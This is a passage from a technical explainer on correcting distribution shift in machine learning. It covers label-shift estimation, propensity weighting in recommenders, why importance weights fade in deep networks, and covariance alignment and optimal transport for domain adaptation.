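$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how little the predictions can respond to a change in the weights. It is 0.088 for the good test and 0.014 for the poor one. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ equals the share of the rarest class in the source, so rare classes make the weights noisy. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class for training when that is possible and the target's class proportions are unknown.

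Noise can also make the estimated illness rate negative. If only 8% of the target tested positive, the equation would give −2.5%. A negative weight would make the training loss fall as the model's errors grew, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained a small network on equal numbers of each digit, and the target sets had random proportions. As the amount of data grew, the method's weight estimates improved faster than those from a form of kernel mean matching adapted to label shift, which was too slow for more than about 8,000 images. Kernel mean matching compares whole images, while the confusion matrix uses only the ten possible predictions. Weighted retraining also improved predictions, including on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On very small datasets, the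 method did worse than the baseline because it used half of the labelled images to estimate the weights.

If the outcome proportions haven't changed, the correction only adds noise. Lipton and colleagues suggest first testing whether the classifier's predictions have the same distribution in the source and target data. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, the outcome proportions differ exactly when the prediction proportions do. This test detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test on whole images in an MNIST experiment that removed half of one digit's training examples.

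### Using the classifier's probabilities

The confusion-matrix method in its basic form treats a patient with a 55% chance of illness like one with a 99% chance, since the classifier labels both as ill. An older method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values and updating the estimates based on them:

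1. Start with the source's outcome shares as a guess for the target.
2. Correct each target example's probabilities for the guessed shares, as in the 79% calculation.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the target to get new shares, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

In the illness example, the first round gives 17.8%, which is the covariate-shift answer. The next three give 24.0%, 27.4% and 28.9%, and the estimates converge to 30%. The procedure looks for the weights that maximise

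$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\log\sum_j w_j\,\hat p(j\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\hat p(j\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this function is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a merely local maximum.

But EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the source examples to which it gives a 70% chance of the outcome, 70% have it. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two equally common classes and is right 80% of the time, but always reports 95% confidence. If 90% of the target belongs to class A, the classifier predicts A for $0.9\times80\%+0.1\times20\%=74\%$ of it. EM assumes 95% accuracy and solves $0.95q+0.05(1-q)=0.74$, so it estimates 77% instead of 90%. Using the confusion matrix would give the right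 answer, because it contains the true accuracy of 80%.

Neural networks are often badly calibrated, but one can adjust their probabilities on held-out source data. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores $z_i$ by one constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues add a constant $b_i$ for each class:

$$\hat p(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i/T+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T+b_j}}.$$

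They compared EM with the confusion-matrix method and with a regularised version that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed in 2019, which penalises weights far from 1. Both confusion-matrix methods used the classifier's probabilities to fill the matrix. The test datasets included CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease. In the source data, 73% of the retinas were healthy. The table gives the median squared error of the weights at the largest sample sizes, without and with the calibration described above.

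| Target | EM | Confusion matrix | Regularised | EM, calibrated | Confusion matrix, calibrated | Regularised, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe shift | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, severe shift | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| Retinas, 50% healthy | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
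| Retinas, 90% healthy | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

Without calibration, the regularised method usually did best and EM usually did worst. With calibration, EM did best except on CIFAR-100 with a mild shift, where the 100 weights were all fairly close to 1 and hard to estimate separately, so pulling them towards 1 helped. The constants for each class were important. Temperature scaling without them only reduced EM's error from 0.0080 to 0.0069 on CIFAR-10 under severe shift.

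More accurate weights don't always make predictions much more accurate. On CIFAR-10 under severe shift, calibration reduced the squared error of the weights by a factor of about 36, but the accuracy gain from correcting the predictions with EM rose only from 5.3 to 5.8 points. When half of the retinas were healthy, calibration hardly changed the weights, yet the gain rose from 2.2 to 4.6 points, presumably because the corrected predictions also depend on the calibrated probabilities.

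Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why calibrated EM tends to perform better. They ran EM after replacing each probability with the average for examples with the same predicted class, which can be calculated from the confusion matrix. These averages are calibrated but no longer distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones. EM then did about as well as the confusion-matrix method, so its usual advantage comes from the finer probabilities, not from how it fits the weights. With the finer probabilities, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

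Garg and colleagues also prove that EM finds the true weights in the limit if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Their bound on the error of the weights has one term that shrinks as target data accumulate and another that is proportional to the calibration error. More target data therefore can't make up for poor calibration. For a classifier that only returns labels, the confusion-matrix method remains the obvious choice.

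### When the outcome is a number

If the outcome is a price or a blood pressure, there is no finite list of weights to solve for. The weight is a function $\eta(y)=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, and *Learning under Target Shift* starts from the identity

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}=\int\eta(y)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,dy.$$

For each kind of input, the ratio on the left is an average of $\eta$ over the outcomes that occur with that input. Averaging smooths out detail, so very different weight functions can give almost the same distribution of inputs, and a little noise in the data can cause large errors in the weights. The paper controls this by penalising large and irregular functions, much as the regularised method does for classes.

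If two blood pressures produce exactly the same symptoms, symptoms can't show which has become more common. This corresponds to a confusion matrix without an inverse. The theory assumes that the true weight function has no part that is undetectable from the inputs in this way, and that it is smooth to a degree measured by $\iota$. The error of the estimated function, measured in a norm that also penalises irregularity, then shrinks like $n^{-\iota/(2\iota+2)}$, the best possible rate under these assumptions. With $\iota=1$, halving the error requires sixteen times as much data.

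The paper also gives a condition under which a regression with estimated weights learns as fast as an ordinary one. If the regression uses $n_f$ labelled examples, the theory requires roughly $n_f^{(\iota+1)/\iota}$ labelled source examples, and as many unlabelled target ones, to estimate the weights. With $\iota=1$ and constants ignored, a regression on 1,000 examples would need a million of each. This is demanding, because someone with a million labelled examples would want to use them for the regression too.

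### Ratings that people choose to give

Suppose 1,000 users of a film service have seen a certain film. A hundred of them rate it, and 80 of these like it. Perhaps every user had a 10% chance of giving a rating, and 800 of the 1,000 like the film. Or perhaps only 400 like it, and users rate it with probability 20% if they like it and 3.3% if they dislike it. Both explanations predict 80 good ratings, 20 bad ratings and 900 users without a rating, who are the unlabelled data.

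If only liking the film influenced who rates it, this would be label shift, and we might estimate the true share from the users' other characteristics, as we did from the test results for the illness. But some users rate nearly everything, and famous films get more ratings from everybody. Differences between rated and unrated films can come from these factors or from people's opinions, and unlabelled data can't separate the two. Weights based on inputs don't solve this either, because ignorability fails.

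A small random sample helps a lot. If the service asks 100 randomly chosen users for their opinion and 40 like the film, the standard error is about 5 points, which clearly rules out 80%. Bayes' rule then gives the propensity, here the probability that a user with rating $r$ reveals it:

$$P(\text{rated}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}.$$

For users who like the film, the propensity is $0.8\times0.1/0.4=20\%$, and for the others it is $0.2\times0.1/0.6=3.3\%$. $P(r)$ comes from the random sample, and the other quantities on the right come from the ordinary ratings. If each rating is weighted by one over its propensity, the 80 good ratings count as 400 and the 20 bad ones as 600. The weight is one over the propensity, not the odds used earlier, because the people who give ratings are part of the target. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 50.

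### Weighted recommendations

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to recommender systems. They treat being shown an item like receiving a medical treatment, in that we only see how people respond to items they tried. For $U$ users and $I$ items, let $\delta_{u,i}$ be the error of a predicted rating and $P_{u,i}$ the propensity. The weighted estimate of the average error over all pairs of users and items is

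$$\hat R=\frac{1}{UI}\sum_{(u,i)\text{ rated}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}.$$

A pair enters the sum with probability $P_{u,i}$, and dividing its term by $P_{u,i}$ cancels this on average, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires every pair to have some chance of receiving a rating, which is the overlap condition again.

To check the estimate against a table with every rating filled in, they used a model to complete a public set of film ratings. They then revealed 5% of the table, making a four- or five-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating. One artificial predictor gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to an equal number of four-star films. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. The plain average over revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reverses the ranking. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102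 and 0.026.

The researchers then used the weighted error for training. Their model, a matrix factorisation, gives each user $u$ and each item $i$ a short list of numbers, $v_u$ and $w_i$, and predicts the rating $v_u\cdot w_i+a_u+b_i+c$. The constants allow for generous users and popular items. Training minimises

$$\sum_{(u,i)\text{ rated}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}+\lambda\big(\|V\|^2+\|W\|^2\big),$$

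where $V$ and $W$ collect the lists and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large values. Setting all propensities equal gives the ordinary method.

### Songs and coats assigned at random

Two real datasets included test ratings for randomly chosen items. In the Yahoo data, 15,400 users had given over 300,000 ratings to songs they chose, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities with Bayes' rule, and tested on the rest.

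They collected the second dataset themselves by asking 290 online workers to look for the coat they most wanted in a simulated shop of 300. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here they estimated the propensities with a logistic regression on recorded characteristics, such as the worker's age group and interest in fashion, the coat's type and colour, and whether the shop had promoted it. This method requires no random sample, but it assumes that the recorded characteristics explain why a worker looked at a coat.

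The table also includes an earlier Bayesian method, which models the ratings and people's choice of what to rate together.

| Model | Yahoo, squared error | Yahoo, absolute error | Coats, squared error | Coats, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1.891 | 1.154 | 1.202 | 0.920 |
| Joint model of ratings and choices | 2.175 | 1.177 | 1.214 | 0.884 |
| Weighted | 0.989 | 0.810 | 1.093 | 0.860 |

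Weighting cut the squared error by 48% on the song ratings and by 9% on the coat ratings. Neither test included a model trained on random ratings, so we can't calculate what share of the gap weighting closed. The best earlier result on the Yahoo song data had a higher squared error than weighting, 1.115, but a slightly lower absolute error, 0.770.

The comparison on the songs wasn't quite even, because only the weighted model used the 2,700 random ratings. Some of its advantage may come from learning that people like random songs less than songs they choose. An unweighted model with its predictions shifted to match the random ratings would have been a useful baseline. The random ratings couldn't have replaced the main dataset, because there is less than one per user, far too few to learn individual tastes, but there are plenty to estimate how common each of the five possible ratings is.

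The gain may be smaller on the coats because the regression misses some of the selection. People look at coats they expect to like, and the recorded characteristics may only partly capture their taste. There may also have been less to correct, since the workers had to rate 24 coats whether they liked them or not.

The propensities for the songs are also crude. They depend only on the rating, so someone who rates everything gets the same weights as someone who rates only favourites. Schnabel and colleagues found that when the estimated propensities $\hat P$ differ from the true propensities $P$, the bias of the weighted estimate comes from the factors $1-P/\hat P$. If the propensity for a bad rating is 3.3% but the estimate is 5%, errors on bad ratings count only two thirds as much as they should. The largest weight also falls from 30 to 20, which reduces the noise, so overestimating small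 propensities can be worthwhile. In their simulations on the film data, weighting never gave a worse estimate of a model's error than the plain average, even when the random sample was so small that the propensities were poor.

### After 2016

In a later overview, also called *Recommendations as Treatments*, Joachims, London and colleagues describe research that treats each recommendation as an action the system takes. This helps when the system chooses at random what to show and records the probabilities, because the propensities are then known exactly, as in the language-model case. Nobody can record the probability that a user decides to rate a film, so self-chosen ratings still require a model of that decision or a random sample.

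*Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) divides later methods for self-chosen data into those that use randomised data to guide training and those that rely on assumptions about how the bias arises. It criticises most of them for needing particular data, model designs or training procedures, which makes them hard to use in industry. Randomised data are also expensive for a company to collect, because it has to show people things they probably won't like.

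Randomly assigned test items give a fair estimate of a recommender's average error over all items, but they contain little information about the top of its list, which matters most. If each worker had ten favourites among the 300 coats, only about 43% of workers would find even one of them among their 16 random coats. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Debias Can be Unreliable*, therefore address bias in how researchers evaluate corrections to recommenders, rather than correcting the recommenders themselves.

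## Cat and dog images: when a neural network ignores the weights

Even exact importance weights don't help if training produces the same model without them. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data, importance weights are the best choice when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and output. Otherwise, equal weights are best.

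Suppose the input $x$ is 1 for 80% of the source and 2 for the other 20%, while the target is half and half. The output is $x^2$, so it is 1 or 4. A model that predicts $bx$ can't match both values, and least squares gives

$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}.$$

The fitted slope is $2.4/1.6=1.5$ on the source and $4.5/2.5=1.8$ on the target. The model trained on the source has a mean squared error of 0.625 on the target. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 move the slope to 1.8 and reduce the error to 0.4. The model can't fit every point, so the weights determine where its errors fall. If we add a second term, making the model $bx+cx^2$, any positive weights give $b=0$ and $c=1$.

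Now suppose the true relation is $y=2x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model again predicts $bx$. Both fits give a slope of 2 on average, but with $n$ examples the variance of the slope is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2x^2]}{\mathbb{E}_S[wx^2]^2}.$$

This is $0.625\,\sigma^2/n$ without weights and $0.85\,\sigma^2/n$ with them. Here weighting removes no bias and raises the variance by 36%.

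Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a correctly specified model has the same best parameters in source and target. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\theta$ any others. At every input $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]\ge 0,$$

because the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since $\theta^*$ is at least as good at each input separately, it is also at least as good on average over any distribution of inputs.

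With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between these extremes, which is one reason to flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1.

### Seventeen weightings of the same photographs

A neural network can often fit its training data without any errors. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that situation. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, half of each, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They compared 17 weightings, ranging from cats counting 256 times as much as dogs to the reverse, and trained the network from nine random starts with each.

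Early in training, a network with a higher weight on dogs labelled more photographs as dogs. This effect faded, and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to the share of photographs labelled as dogs. The same happened with photographs of other things, such as cars and ships. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85%.

The networks also mostly agreed on individual photographs. For each of the 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine random starts. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test photograph. Among networks that differed only in their random start, 78% agreed. Changing the weights therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the start, though the comparison is a little uneven because majority votes vary less than single networks.

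Several changes to the training made a difference:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also preserved an effect in a larger network. Without it, the effect disappeared.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off half of the hidden units at each step, restored nothing, although people often use it for the same purpose as L2 regularisation.

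When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network learned the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little influence.

In the main experiment the classes were equally common in training and testing, so it did no harm that the weights lost their effect. But when Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network labelled too many photographs as the more common animal, and weights meant to compensate for the imbalance failed to do so. They suggest removing examples from the larger class instead, if the training set is big enough. Unlike weighting, this changes which points the network has to fit.

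These results also qualify the benefit of weighted retraining under label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only 10 epochs. In a similar test with all ten classes, Byrd and Lipton found that weighting helped early in training but that the benefit faded, and some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle.

### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. For large margins the loss is almost exactly $e^{-z}$. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its scores always lowers the loss further, so the scores keep growing.

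Suppose that each photograph is described by one number $x$, the cat nearest to the dogs is at 0, and the dog nearest to the cats is at 1. The classifier's score is $s(x-t)$, where $t$ is the boundary and $s$ the steepness. If cats count $w$ times as much as dogs, the loss from these two photographs is about

$$w\,e^{-st}+e^{-s(1-t)},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad t=\frac12+\frac{\log w}{2s}.$$

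With $w=256$, the boundary is at 0.78 when $s=10$, at 0.53 when $s=100$ and at 0.503 when $s=1{,}000$. As the scores grow, the boundary approaches the midpoint regardless of the weights. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. Photographs farther from the boundary hardly matter, because their losses are exponentially smaller.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved more generally that when a linear classifier is trained on perfectly separable classes, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary for any positive weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. We would expect this result because a weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and copies of a point don't change which boundary is farthest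 from the nearest points.

The weights do affect the speed. After $k$ steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log k}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, $M$ limits the size of the weights, and $p^*$ describes how much each of the $n$ examples contributes to the maximum-margin boundary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is small when the weights emphasise the same examples as $p^*$, mainly those near the boundary. The bound depends on the number of steps only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. This fits the slow fading in the photograph experiments, which continued long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy.

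Xu and colleagues showed that if no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights determine part of the solution and shift the boundary, much as they changed the slope of the misspecified line.

The formula for $t$ also explains the effect of L2 regularisation. If the penalty keeps the steepness at 10, the boundary stays at 0.78 instead of moving to 0.5. The size of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty for that purpose. Dropout doesn't penalise large scores, so it leaves the limit unchanged. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why batch normalisation helped, because networks that used it still produced large scores.

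### A loss with a longer tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss, not the flexibility of the network. They propose a loss that falls like $1/z^\alpha$ for large margins. In the one-dimensional example, the loss from the two nearest photographs becomes

$$\frac{w}{(st)^\alpha}+\frac{1}{(s(1-t))^\alpha},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad\frac{t}{1-t}=w^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

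The steepness $s$ cancels, so with $\alpha=1$ and $w=256$, the boundary stays at $16/17=0.94$ however long training lasts. Wang and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, the limit of gradient descent depends on the weights whenever the loss has such a tail.

The ordinary importance weights are not necessarily the best ones for this loss. Wang and colleagues studied two classes of examples in a space with far more dimensions than examples. When the larger class had $\tau$ times as many training examples and the test set was balanced, the best weight for the smaller class was about $\tau^3$, rather than the ordinary $\tau$. If the ratio is 10 to 1, that weight is about 1,000.

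The cube comes from how margins grow when $\alpha=1$. With so many dimensions, each example is nearly orthogonal to the others, and the margin $z$ of an example with weight $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w/z^2$. Thus $z^3$ grows in proportion to $w$, and the example's total contribution to the classifier is proportional to $w^{1/3}$. The smaller class has $1/\tau$ as many examples as the larger one, so each must contribute $\tau$ times as much, which requires $w=\tau^3$. With this weight, the error approaches zero in large samples if the classes are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier can still be wrong on at least one eighth of a balanced test set when the imbalance is severe.

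Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks beyond the point where they reached 100% training accuracy. One network classified images of cats and dogs after training on about 4,000 cats and 400 dogs. Another, pretrained on a large image collection, classified hair colour in portraits. The portraits fell into four groups by sex and hair colour, the smallest with 33 training examples. On balanced test sets for both tasks, the weighted polynomial loss gave higher accuracy than the weighted logistic-type loss, by up to 9%. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the portraits widened the gap.

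Simpler remedies also worked. Stopping training early improved results with both losses, and the polynomial loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on the cat and dog images. Discarding examples from the larger groups was another strong alternative. A different loss designed for imbalanced data beat the polynomial loss by 2% on the cat and dog images, but only after a more thorough search for its settings. Long-trained networks can therefore respond to weights when trained with the polynomial loss, but it is not clearly the best way to correct a shift.

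### Weights that change during training

Some methods update the example weights during training, usually to emphasise examples or groups on which the model does badly. Distributionally robust optimisation, for instance, trains for the worst case among several possible target distributions. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that many such methods end up with nearly the same model as plain training, which is technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

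Consider a linear regression with three parameters and two training examples, with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and outputs 4 and 5. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each input vector to the parameters, so if they start at zero, they always have the form $(a,b,a+b)$. An exact fit requires $2a+b=4$ and $a+2b=5$, so the parameters must end at $(1,2,3)$. Other exact fits exist, such as $(4,5,0)$, but training can't reach them. Weighting the examples only changes how much of each input vector a step adds, so it changes the path to $(1,2,3)$ but not the endpoint.

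Zhai and colleagues extended this argument to very wide neural networks with squared loss, provided the weights settle at positive values. They also demonstrated it with a linear model with 784 parameters and six images of digits, where plain training, importance weighting and a robust method all reached the same parameters.

An L2 penalty helps only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training data closely. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of plain training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the experiment with six images, a penalty of 0.1 made no difference, while a penalty of 10 led to different parameters but kept the training loss above zero.

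The theory requires long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, which may not describe the networks people use. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that robust methods can beat plain training on some easy tasks if training stops early. They suggest adding training data, starting from a pretrained model or changing the loss. Their classification results use the logistic loss, so they don't conflict with the results for losses with polynomial tails.

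### Short training and pretrained models

The photograph experiments date from a time when researchers trained small networks on a fixed dataset for hundreds of epochs. Vo (2025) repeated them in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, using 500 epochs and three random starts, and the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. Vo also tried to test covariate shift by changing the proportions of cats and dogs among animals, and of cars and trucks among vehicles. That test is uninformative because every network, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50%.

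Large pretrained models usually get much less training on each new dataset. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early pretrained language model, on judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train it for three or four. The weights will therefore normally still have some effect when training ends, but how much depends on when one stops. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new answers instead of fitting a fixed set of labels, which is probably one reason token weights made a lasting difference there.

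Weights can influence a larger model, as *PriFT* (2026) shows. It trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 medical questions, giving each token its own weight. Computing the weights from the original pretrained model gave better results than computing them from the model as it changed during training. But these weights came from rules of thumb, not from ratios of target to source probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether importance weights can correct distribution shift in such a model.

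### When unweighted training is already the best choice

If the model is correctly specified, it may be an advantage that the weights have no effect. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, considered models with a fixed list of parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the source outputs most probable, without weights. With enough data, its excess loss on the target is, up to a constant and a logarithm, at most

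$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the target. Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method without target labels can improve on this by more than such factors.

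In the example with $y=2x$ and noise of variance 1, $\mathcal{I}_S=1.6$ and $\mathcal{I}_T=2.5$, so the trace is 1.56. The corresponding quantity for weighted training is 2.13, again 36% higher.

The difference can be far larger with many inputs. In the supernova section's example of 50 inputs whose means differ by 0.3 standard deviations, weighting reduces the effective sample size about ninetyfold. For an unweighted linear regression, the trace is the number of inputs plus the squared distance between the means, or $50+50\times0.3^2=54.5$, compared with 50 without the shift. The shift therefore makes unweighted regression only 9% worse, provided that the true relation is linear.

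If the relation isn't linear, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model for the target, while weighted training converges to the best available one. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. But their theorem also requires that the loss have a single minimum and that the data determine every parameter. A network that can fit its training set in many ways doesn't meet these requirements.

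Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, reached a similar conclusion for kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve and penalises irregular ones. If no importance weight exceeds $B$, unweighted kernel ridge regression is the best possible method up to constant and logarithmic factors, provided the penalty is adjusted to $B$. This adjustment matters because the penalty distorts the curve most where source examples are scarce, and the target may have up to $B$ times as many examples there. For one common class of kernels, the right penalty is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$ and the error to $(B/n)^{2/3}$, so raising $B$ from 1 to 8 halves the right penalty and quadruples the error.

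Adjusting the penalty is essential under covariate shift. Without a shift, a fixed limit on how irregular the curve may be works just as well, but with one, the fixed limit can fail even if the true curve satisfies it. Ma and colleagues constructed cases in which $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$ and the error does not approach zero with a fixed limit, but shrinks like $n^{-2/9}$ with a penalty. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extended the analysis of kernel methods to other losses, including those for classification.

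When the weights have no upper limit but a finite second moment $V^2$, Ma and colleagues do recommend weighting, with each weight capped at $\sqrt{nV^2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and $V^2=4$, the cap is 200. The cap rises as $n$ grows, so the bias it causes shrinks toward zero.

Their optimality results concern the worst case for a given $B$ or $V^2$, so weights may still help with a particular source and target. They also assume that the true relation is among the curves the method can fit. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 study by Gogolashvili and colleagues that found weighting remains necessary for flexible, non-parametric models when this assumption fails.

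## Twenty adaptation methods compared on 51 shifts

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 methods that weight or move the examples, using four simulated shifts and 51 real ones. They also studied how to choose a method's settings without target labels, and found that how the settings were chosen mattered a great deal.

### Matching averages and covariances

The blood-test example in the first section had one input, so matching the average and the standard deviation was enough. With several inputs, the correlations between them can also change. The covariance matrix $C$ records all of this, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CORAL (correlation alignment), which takes four lines of code. After centring both datasets, it works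 as follows:

1. Multiply the source inputs by $C_S^{-1/2}$. They are now uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Multiply the result by $C_T^{1/2}$, which gives the source inputs the target's variances and correlations.
3. Train a classifier on the moved source examples with their original labels, and apply it to the target.

Linear optimal transport also matches the averages and covariances, but it uses the map

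$$T(x)=m_T+A(x-m_S),\qquad A=C_S^{-1/2}\big(C_S^{1/2}\,C_T\,C_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_S^{-1/2},$$

where $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the averages.

Suppose two laboratories each take two measurements per patient, and all averages are zero. At the source laboratory the measurements $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, with standard deviations 2 and 1. The target laboratory's instrument mixes them and reports $2a+b$ and $a+2b$. The covariance matrices are then

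$$C_S=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_T=\begin{pmatrix}17&10\\10&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows where three methods would move two source patients.

| Source readings | Correct target readings | Rescaling each input separately | CORAL | Linear transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (4.12, 0) | (3.78, 1.64) | (4, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2.83) | (1.64, 2.30) | (1, 2) |

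Rescaling each variable separately misses the correlation. CORAL and linear transport both reproduce $C_T$ exactly, but they map individual patients to different points. They can differ because rotating the data by any angle right after CORAL's first step doesn't change the final covariances. CORAL uses no rotation, while linear transport uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance the points move, which is 10 here, compared with 10.27 for CORAL.

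Moving the points least gives the right answer here because the instrument only stretches the data along perpendicular directions, without turning or flipping them, so its matrix is symmetric and positive definite. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, show that the formula then recovers the true map for distributions of any shape with finite variances. If the true change isn't linear, matching covariances may not be enough. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) describes this limitation of CORAL, which may not preserve more complicated structure in the data.

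A linear map is also fairly easy to estimate. Flamary and colleagues prove that its error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with $n$ samples, whereas the error for an unrestricted map may shrink only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $d$ inputs. With 10 inputs, halving the error takes four times as much data for the linear map and may take about a thousand times as much for the unrestricted one. If the labels stay the same when the inputs move, a classifier corrected with the linear map approaches the best possible target error without target labels.

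The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with artificial motion blur. A network trained on sharp digits performed as well as one trained on blurred digits once the researchers had estimated the map from about a thousand unlabelled images of each kind. This was a favourable case, since a blur is a linear map.

### The cheapest reassignment

General optimal transport drops the restriction to linear maps. Given 100 source points and 100 target points, it pairs each source point with a different target point so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible. When the numbers differ, a source point may divide its mass among several target points. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from source point $x_i$ to target point $x'_j$, the problem is

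$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|x_i-x'_j\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1{n_S},\quad\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1{n_T}.$$

Each source point then moves to the weighted average of the target points that received its mass, and keeps its label.

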